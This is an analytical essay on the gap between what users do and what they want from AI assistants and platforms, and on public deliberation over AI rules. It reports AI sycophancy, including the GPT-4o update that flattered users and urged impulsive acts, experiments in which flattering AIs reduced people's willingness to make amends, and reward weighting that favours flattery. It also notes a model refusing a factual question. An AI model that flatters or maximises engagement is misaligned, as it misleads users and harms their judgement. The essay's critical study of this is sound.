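A party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of someone browsing an online platform. The user has a reflective side, which knows what she wants from the visit, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of her.

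Each item is worth v to her reflective side while she is still interested, but looking at it means giving up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks her impulsive side and she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's "moreishness".

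Her visit has two phases. While she is still interested, she looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, her impulsive side keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

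The table sets W at 1 and compares three ways of making the same session longer.

| Version of the product | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three changes lengthen the average session from two items to five, but only one makes the user better off. A company that measures session length alone can't tell them apart. The last row could apply even to a user with no impulsive side, if the assistant takes five messages to do what it used to do in two.

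If the company keeps making the product harder to put down, then when p reaches 0.8, sessions reach six items and welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point the user's reflective side decides not to visit at all, so use is highest just before the user quits. Minimizing p isn't always right either, because content that is harder to put down can also be more enjoyable. If v is 3 + 2p, welfare is 4 when p is zero, 5 when p is 0.5 and 3.2 when p is 0.8.

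The company in this model wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it treats use as a measure of happiness. Real companies also earn money from use, which makes the problem worse. The model is theoretical and uses no data, and it assumes that the reflective side is the one that counts. It also fits an endless feed better than a chatbot. Kleinberg and colleagues note that having to choose what comes next interrupts the impulsive side, and a chatbot user normally has to write the next message. An assistant that ends every reply with a tempting offer to continue is more like a feed.

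### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether people wanted the tweets ranked highest this way. For each of 806 users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets shuffled together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

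The algorithm's choices were angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Users rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set, but rated its tweets overall 0.06 standard deviations higher. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to stated preferences. That conclusion is fair for political tweets but too strong for Twitter as a whole. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the chronological set would get a higher rating than one of the algorithm's about 55% of the time.

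Twitter had found in experiments that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Together with the audit, this suggests that people spent longer on a service whose political content they liked less. But the two findings come from different studies, so they don't show that the users who stayed longer were dissatisfied.

The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people apparently want to see some of it, even on reflection. This timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had picked, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers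 broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more of their own side. A company that follows stated preferences therefore still has to decide what to do when users want something that may be bad for everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update

AI developers have run into a similar problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

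*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the main signal's weight is below two-thirds, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good. A developer who doesn't measure sycophancy won't notice the change.

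OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

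This is good evidence that users in a trial can like a product that its maker withdraws days later, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were to blame. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and doesn't report training the same model without them. Feedback also helped to uncover the problem, since OpenAI monitored it, among other things, in the two days after the release. The company has since promised to block releases over problems like this even when user trials look good.

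### Experiments on flattery

Controlled experiments can show more directly whether people prefer an assistant that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. The half whose AI took their side came away feeling 25% more in the right than the other half and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the AI's responses 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

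The researchers instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of being told off. Given how harsh that version was, a 9% difference in ratings is surprisingly small. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

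Their two experiments with imaginary conflicts avoid this second problem, because readers of an online forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants who read a flattering reply again felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. The researchers also gave 11 AI models 2,000 forum posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

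*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives by the end than those who had the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The flattering AI's users didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

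In another of their experiments, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

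When asked what they wanted when seeking advice, a separate group of 228 people said they valued emotional support much more from people close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. A designer relying on those answers would concentrate on information, but the flattering AI provided information no better than the neutral one did. Its advantage was in emotional support, which people had said they would rather get from those close to them. This could be a real gap between what people say and what they choose, or people may not have known they would enjoy such support from an AI until they tried it.

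An October 2026 study by Hall and Hart found a similar split. According to Lee's (2026) Korean-language account, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The third chatbot, a popular one with its default settings, had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

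Ratings from everyday use suggest that a thumbs-up is most misleading when the user has come to believe something false. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. The share was also above normal where users' beliefs about reality had actually become distorted, but well below normal where their value judgements or actions had. A plausible explanation is that people mark down advice they have come to regret but not falsehoods they still believe, in which case ratings would reflect only the harms that users notice.

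### Liking a companion and wanting it back

Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience (getting pleasure from it) from "wanting" it (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI companions.

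Researchers directly adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that shared feelings and tried to befriend the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They never rated the friendly versions as significantly more helpful.

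Measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. People with a friendly version reported more sadness when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and their sadness grew faster. By the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. After a month, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

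A developer who trained a model on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant later. The friendly versions were still slightly more engaging after four weeks, though, so first impressions were right about the direction of the effect. Moderate friendliness also appealed more than the most intense kind, so training on ratings wouldn't necessarily push a model towards extreme friendliness.

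The evidence on wanting is less direct. Participants were told when to come back, so the trial couldn't measure whether they would have returned by themselves, and most of the measures were answers to questions. In the one behavioural test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did, but the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were random. Comparing versions of the AI is more useful. Roughly 25% of people given a friendly version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those given a cold one. The difference is only just statistically significant, and was larger when the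 conversations were about personal matters.

The trial also tested memory by letting some participants talk to a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, rating the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among participants whose model had no such access. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. Developers therefore can't assume that users value a feature just because they notice it, though memory may matter more when an assistant is helping with a long project than in a ten-minute chat.

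### What professionals say they do with AI

People's descriptions of their own use can also differ from the records. Anthropic (2025) had an AI interview 1,250 professionals about their work. 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic classified actual conversations with Claude, 47% were collaborative, Claude did the task in 49%, and the rest were unclear.

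Nobody matched the interviewees' answers with their own chats, so the difference between the interviews and the conversations doesn't show that people exaggerate their own part in the work. The interviewees came from crowdworking platforms and could be describing any AI product, while the conversations came from Claude's users. Anthropic adds that people may rework what Claude produces after the chat ends, which the records would miss. Some people may still exaggerate, particularly as many interviewees mentioned a stigma around using AI.

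The self-reported percentages are also shares of people, while the percentages from usage records are shares of conversations. Imagine 100 professionals, of whom 65 mainly collaborate with AI and have three conversations a week, while 35 mainly hand tasks over and have six. Together they have 195 collaborative conversations and 210 in which they hand tasks over. The survey would show 65% collaborating and the records would show 48%, though everyone described their habits correctly and the records are accurate. To find out whether people misdescribe what they do, researchers would have to ask participants for permission to look at their conversations, and count both the self-reports and the usage by person.

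### The case for behavioural data

Developers should still pay attention to what people do. The most obvious advantage of behavioural data is scale. Suppose about 10% of users switch memory off, and a company wants to know whether a new explanation of the feature changes that. With 1,000 users in each group, it can reliably detect a change of about 3.8 percentage points, and with a million in each, 0.12 points. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce far less data than use does and will always cost more, so a company can't simply replace behavioural data with surveys. However, collecting more behavioural data doesn't correct a bias towards flattery.

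Behavioural data also come from real life. A user asking about her own rash has more reason to care about the reply than a rater working through a list of prompts. Users also run into problems that researchers did not think to ask about. If people keep asking the assistant to redo its summaries, the summaries are probably flawed, even if nobody has complained about them in a survey.

Users also don't have to put their wishes into words. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI agent learned as much about a person from two past choices as from her written instructions. Many preferences about an assistant can probably be learned from choices in the same way. Someone may find one reply easier to follow than another without being able to say that the first had shorter paragraphs.

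Usage data are most reliable when the user can quickly see whether a reply was good, as with a recipe conversion or code that runs. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use comes close to maximising welfare if none of the content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable. Personal advice and companionship fall far short of those conditions.

### Checking what use means

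One check is to ask for ratings after users have had time to see the results. *RLHS* (2025) compared AI models trained on immediate ratings with models trained on ratings made in simulated hindsight. The hindsight-trained models scored lower on immediate satisfaction but higher in hindsight, and they provided more real benefit and led to less regret. A company could do something similar by asking a random sample of users after a week whether they had followed the advice and were glad they did. Many won't reply, and people who never discover that the advice was wrong will still rate it highly, so delay helps most when the outcome is easy to see.

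Companies can also measure regret directly by asking people how long they wanted to spend and comparing that with how long they spent. The user of the version that is harder to put down wanted two items and looked at five. Minimising regret is a poor goal on its own, because a product that nobody uses causes none, but measuring it helps a company interpret its logs. It also helps to ask a sample of people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the same example, average welfare is about 2 for sessions of one to four items and about −1.5 for sessions of ten, whereas if the product is simply interesting for longer, welfare keeps rising with length. A few thousand answers could therefore be enough for the company to judge whether millions of long sessions are a good sign.

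The report should list the number of people who come separately from how much they use. Suppose 100 people a day look at two items each, and after a change 70 people a day look at five each. Average use has risen, and total use has risen from 200 items to 350, but 30 fewer people come each day.

Varying the defaults at random shows how much use depends on the design. A developer could switch memory on for some new users and off for others, or remove the closing offer of further help from half of its assistant's replies. If conversations become shorter without the offer and people are just as satisfied a week later, the offer was mostly prolonging conversations. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest interpreting the effect of break reminders in a similar way. A reminder makes little difference to someone who still wants to continue, so if many people leave as soon as they see one, they were probably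 staying on impulse.

Finally, a log should record all the options the user had and how they were laid out, since many MIT students took whichever type of wallet came first. The flattering AI's 54.6% came from a choice of three. An assistant that showed people it had understood them and then disagreed might have beaten all three, but it wasn't an option. Similarly, a user who leaves memory on when the only alternative is switching it off completely may want the assistant to remember her recipes but forget her diagnosis. The developer can find out only by offering that option to some users and seeing how many take it.

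## Public deliberation on how AI should behave

Deliberation, meaning structured discussion with balanced information before people give their views, can help developers learn what usage data doesn't show. For example, a developer can count how many users choose to let an assistant remember their recipes but forget their diagnoses. Deliberation is a way to find out what those users would think of the option after talking to someone whose partner reads her phone.

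Participants learn facts such as what an assistant stores and who can see it. They also hear why people whose lives differ from theirs think as they do. Since they are discussing a rule for everyone, they have more reason to answer as citizens than as users. A woman who likes her assistant to remember her family's health problems might come to support a delete button even if she never expects to use it.

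Collecting a thousand separate votes does none of this, although organisers often describe it in similar terms. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) connects the two approaches to different theories of democracy. Social choice theory combines people's preferences by calculation, as does training on pairwise comparisons. Deliberative theory puts more weight on people discussing the arguments. The best-known attempts to involve the public in AI rules have mostly collected votes or rankings, including one that its organisers called an assembly.

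### The 2023 assembly on AI risk

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran this assembly in June 2023. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the findings. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans took part, matching the census on age, gender, income and region. They compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, picking the more important one in each pair, and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the final 136 statements.

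The winning statement, written by a participant, was that people should fully understand AI, and that relying too much on something they don't understand is a "huge concern". It combines two ideas, so the votes can't show which one people cared about more. The statement in last place called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". The organisers concluded that people want regulation. That is probably right, but hardly anyone would vote to let a technology run wild, so a milder statement about avoiding unnecessary rules would have been a better test.

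They also concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, because statements about oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. But oversight and understanding had only five statements each, so a few well-worded ones could have given them the highest averages. Someone mainly worried about disinformation might also vote for oversight as the way to prevent it.

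The only real discussion was a roundtable between OpenAI and six volunteers. The organisers chose them from the first volunteers to reply, after a short conversation with each. One used ChatGPT daily and compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes. She feared that AI would do the same to critical thinking, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". An explanation like this is more useful to a developer than a score of 67, but six volunteers can't show how many people share the worry.

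In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed related work it was already doing. It did not name any change to a model or rule that resulted from the assembly.

### From votes to a trained model

Later in 2023, the same group and Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants could not reply to each other, although Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation. They suggest letting participants deliberate in future.

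Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training on principles couldn't achieve, which left 275. They then had to decide which of these had enough support. Simply counting votes would have let a large group outvote a small one, so they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other:

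GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 86% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, which is above the cut-off of about 0.72 for inclusion in the constitution. If 98% of group A but only 64% of group B agree with another statement, its overall support is also 86%, but it scores 0.98 × 0.64 = 0.63 and is left out.

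*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair. The scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority whose members are spread across both. If 90% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes, even if every disabled participant is among the other 10%.

The scores are also imprecise. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or roughly 140 per statement, perhaps 90 from group A and 50 from group B. With so few votes, a statement whose true score is 0.72, the cut-off, could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so a second sample of Americans would probably have produced a noticeably different constitution. The researchers chose the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, not because 0.72 marks a meaningful level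 of support.

Finally, they merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models trained on them did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. This is encouraging, but the nine results all come from one pair of models, so they are not independent. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

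Raters did see a small difference in harm. The models' scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so raters preferred one model to the other about 53% of the time. The paper labels the scale harmlessness in its text but harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The models also behaved differently in ways that fit their principles. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political survey questions, however, the public model declined to give an opinion more often. As a result, even though it followed the public's principles, its answers resembled those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less than the other model's did.

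The experiment did not directly measure whether the model follows the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. The researchers also did not ask the participants whether they liked the result. They could have shown each participant unlabelled pairs of answers from the two models and asked which answer in each pair came closer to what she had voted for.

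According to its model card for Claude 3, published in 2024, Anthropic drew on this research to add a principle on respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution. It was one principle out of dozens, but it affected a product that people used.

### Ranking answers to revise OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's 2025 exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), started from examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. Using examples avoids a weakness of the Polis exercise, in which two people could both vote for "respectful" and mean different things.

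OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, by having an AI model rank the same responses according to the rules. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted how often both put a pair of responses in the same order, that figure should be compared with the 50% a random ranking would score. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might agree with people partly because its earlier training included data about human preferences. Having the same model rank the responses without the rules would show how much the rules contribute.

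Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the ranker's judgments closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read people's answers and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

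OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting others "based on principle or feasibility". Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single reply, such as whether a permissive rule could allow political persuasion on a massive scale. OpenAI also says that people judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance.

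These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as binding, but also to have held a discussion, because participants can't weigh a risk that nobody has mentioned to them. OpenAI itself says that more consequential changes need more deliberation. It did not show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether it interpreted their views correctly. Konya, Schirch and colleagues had already tested a process that includes this step in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). An AI model turns points of agreement into a draft policy, experts and members of the public revise it, and the public votes on the final text.

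### What changed when people talked

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run the largest discussions about AI chatbots, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the questionnaire again.

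In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI should behave over a weekend, at an event organised with Meta. They met by video in small groups, using software that managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was rude. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares them with 1,108 people who answered the questionnaires but did not take part in the discussions.

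One set of proposals dealt with whether a chatbot should use past conversations to give people a better experience. The table shows average support, from 0 to 10, for two versions. The "net change" is how much more participants' views moved than the comparison group's.

| Country | Even if the user isn't told | Net change | If the user is told and can delete the history | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
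| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.15 | 7.95 → 8.27 | +0.57 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.46 (not significant) | 7.60 → 7.84 | +0.33 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.49 | 7.32 → 8.15 | +0.99 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.60 | 6.98 → 7.50 | +0.51 |

Discussion seems to have made people distinguish more sharply between the two. Among Americans, the difference in support nearly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.4 points. People came to care more about the conditions, rather than simply becoming more worried or more enthusiastic about chatbots. A general question about privacy would not have shown this change.

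Support for using conversations without telling people also fell in the comparison group, which took no part in the discussions. The fall was about half as large as among participants in Germany, and more than a third as large in the United States. Answering the first questionnaire may have made people think about the subject, or they may have seen something in the news. Reporting only the participants' before-and-after figures would attribute these changes to deliberation too.

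Discussion changed opinions little on most subjects. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant net change, when about seven would be expected by chance. In the United States, only four of the 36 proposals showed such a change, and two of those were about past conversations. Chang and colleagues point out that it is also useful to know when an opinion doesn't change after a weekend of counterarguments, although the lack of change could also mean that the arguments weren't very good.

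After deliberation, the share of Americans who favoured using conversations with notice and deletion rose by 10.7 percentage points, while the share answering "do not know" fell by 8.1 points and opposition fell by only 2.9. Deliberation may therefore have led more people to form a view than to change one.

Other changes are harder to attribute to the discussion. The share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, but the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%. Trying a chatbot may have made some people more positive.

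A forum in October 2024 put similar questions to 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they broadly supported personalised AI with limits. The newest results, published in 2026, come from a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, which involved six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to those if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so readers can't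 tell which of these views came from the discussion and which participants already held.

### Letting AI mediate, and asking what matters

Discussions among hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to AI. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. An AI model drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those predictions to pick one that should rank well across the group. Members then criticise the chosen statement, and the model revises it.

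In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI seems to be good at finding wording that people can accept. But participants exchanged views only through the AI, which did not check their facts, so the process is better at conveying other people's reasons than at providing information. Agreement on wording can also hide a dispute. For example, a whole group might accept "Assistants should remember only what is useful" while disagreeing about what is useful.

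It also matters who controls the mediator. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern discussions of this kind. The concern is greater when the subject is AI, because a company could supply both the product under discussion and the software that summarises what people think of it.

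In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose moral graphs, which avoid the search for a shared statement. Participants describe what they pay attention to when they choose well in a particular situation, and each answer becomes a "values card". Other participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation, and the graph records these judgements as arrows between cards.

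Suppose a user tells her assistant about a diagnosis. The instruction on one card might be to notice whether remembering it would spare her from explaining it again, and on another, to notice whether she can decide who finds out. If most people judge that someone who moves from the first concern to the second has become wiser, the arrow points to the second. People who disagree about whether memory should be on can still agree on this, and the developer learns a reason it can apply to other sensitive facts.

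The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a girl who is considering an abortion. 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest, which is impressive for such a subject. But this doesn't show that a model built on the graph would give better advice, and participants judged the cards without debating them with each other. When asked which value is "wiser", someone may also pick the one that sounds more thoughtful rather than the one she would want an assistant to act on.

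### Are considered views more credible?

Some researchers already use deliberation as a standard for judging other influences. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six AI models, and compared the changes in their opinions with changes in four of Stanford's deliberative polls. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that, by this standard, an AI should influence people much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. This is a sensible way to distinguish persuasion that people might welcome from manipulation. But the comparison assumes that deliberation moves people in a good direction, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

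One way to test considered views is to see whether they last. At America in One Room in 2019, James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, and his colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters to discuss five national issues over a weekend. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that participants' votes about a year later differed significantly from those of a comparison group. Fishkin and his colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a similar follow-up at the US midterm elections, after a larger experiment.

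This is the best evidence that deliberation affects what people do, and not just how they answer a questionnaire soon afterwards. It doesn't show that the later votes were better, since advertising can have lasting effects too. Voting is also an unusually favourable test, because it is a public decision like the ones people had discussed, and candidates and parties remind voters of the issues for months. AI users get no such reminders of what they said about, for example, deleting their chat history.

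None of the AI projects described here has reported whether participants later behaved in line with their considered views. A company could find out fairly easily by asking forum participants and a comparison group for permission to track, over the next six months, whether they check, change or delete what its assistant remembers. If people who came to value deletion never delete anything, they may just want the option, so the researchers should also ask whether they would object to losing it.

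Considered views can also go out of date. After the 2023 assembly, the Collective Intelligence Project recommended telling users that a chatbot "has no memory" and won't recall what they said the day before. This was accurate at the time, but by early 2025 Meta was giving its assistant a memory. The organisers of the Polis exercise removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a model couldn't do so. Now that some assistants can send emails, whether they should report it is a practical question. Repeating the questionnaire with the same people after a major change in the product would show which of their conclusions still hold.

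### Who takes part

Voters want a say in AI development, according to a September 2026 poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Far fewer people will give up a weekend to take part. Of the 16,344 people interviewed for the 2023 forum, a third said they were interested, and 39% of those invited took part. At those rates, only about 13% of people would both say yes and turn up, which is a sizeable gap between what people say and what they do.

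Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results apply to each country's general population. They recruited from an opt-in panel and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But this weighting can't correct for an interest in technology. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew survey that March found that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. The forum is better evidence of how discussion changes the views of interested people than of what a whole country would think.

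The comparison group only partly solves this. Its members had also said they were interested, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74% of them completed the study, against 39% of those invited to the discussions. The people who attended for a weekend may have been more willing to change their minds than those who only filled in a second questionnaire. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying people properly, helping with childcare and keeping events short. They should also report how the people who dropped out had answered the first questionnaire.

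Even a perfectly representative sample becomes unlike the public over a weekend of deliberation, because its members learn things that other people don't know. Fishkin replies that this is the purpose of the exercise, which shows what the public would think under better conditions. That defence works if the developer wants advice on a rule, but it is weaker if the developer wants to predict how people will react to a product, since most users will never see the briefing materials. For example, participants may accept an assistant that remembers conversations because they have just learned how to delete them, while ordinary users don't know that they can.

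One solution would be to let everybody deliberate. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* cites a 2004 proposal for a national "Deliberation Day" before elections, and suggests that automated moderators could make mass participation more realistic. A cheaper option is to give a new sample of people a one-page summary of the arguments that participants found most important. If their views move in the same direction as the participants' did, the developer has some reason to think that the public would accept the conclusion once it heard the arguments.

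### Group pressure and framing

People may also change their answers to fit in with their group or to defer to its most confident member. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by collecting opinions in individual questionnaires instead of asking groups for a joint verdict. The average change in opinion can't show whether this worked. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, and after deliberation their average rises by one point. If they now rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9, everyone has moved by the same amount and the same people are still the most opposed. If they rate it 8, 6, 4 and 6, the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether people move in parallel or change who they agree with reveals more than whether the group became more or less polarised.

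People may change their views during deliberation because of good arguments or social pressure. As a check, researchers can randomly assign people to small groups and see whether views end up more alike within groups than between them. Some similarity within groups is expected because each group hears different arguments, but strong clustering would suggest that the result depends on who happened to be in each group.

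Clustering also makes the results less certain. Chang and colleagues used tests that treat participants as independent of each other. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05 between members' changes of opinion, the true margin of error would be about 20% wider than these tests assume. The large shifts in the table would still be significant, but some of the barely significant ones might not be.

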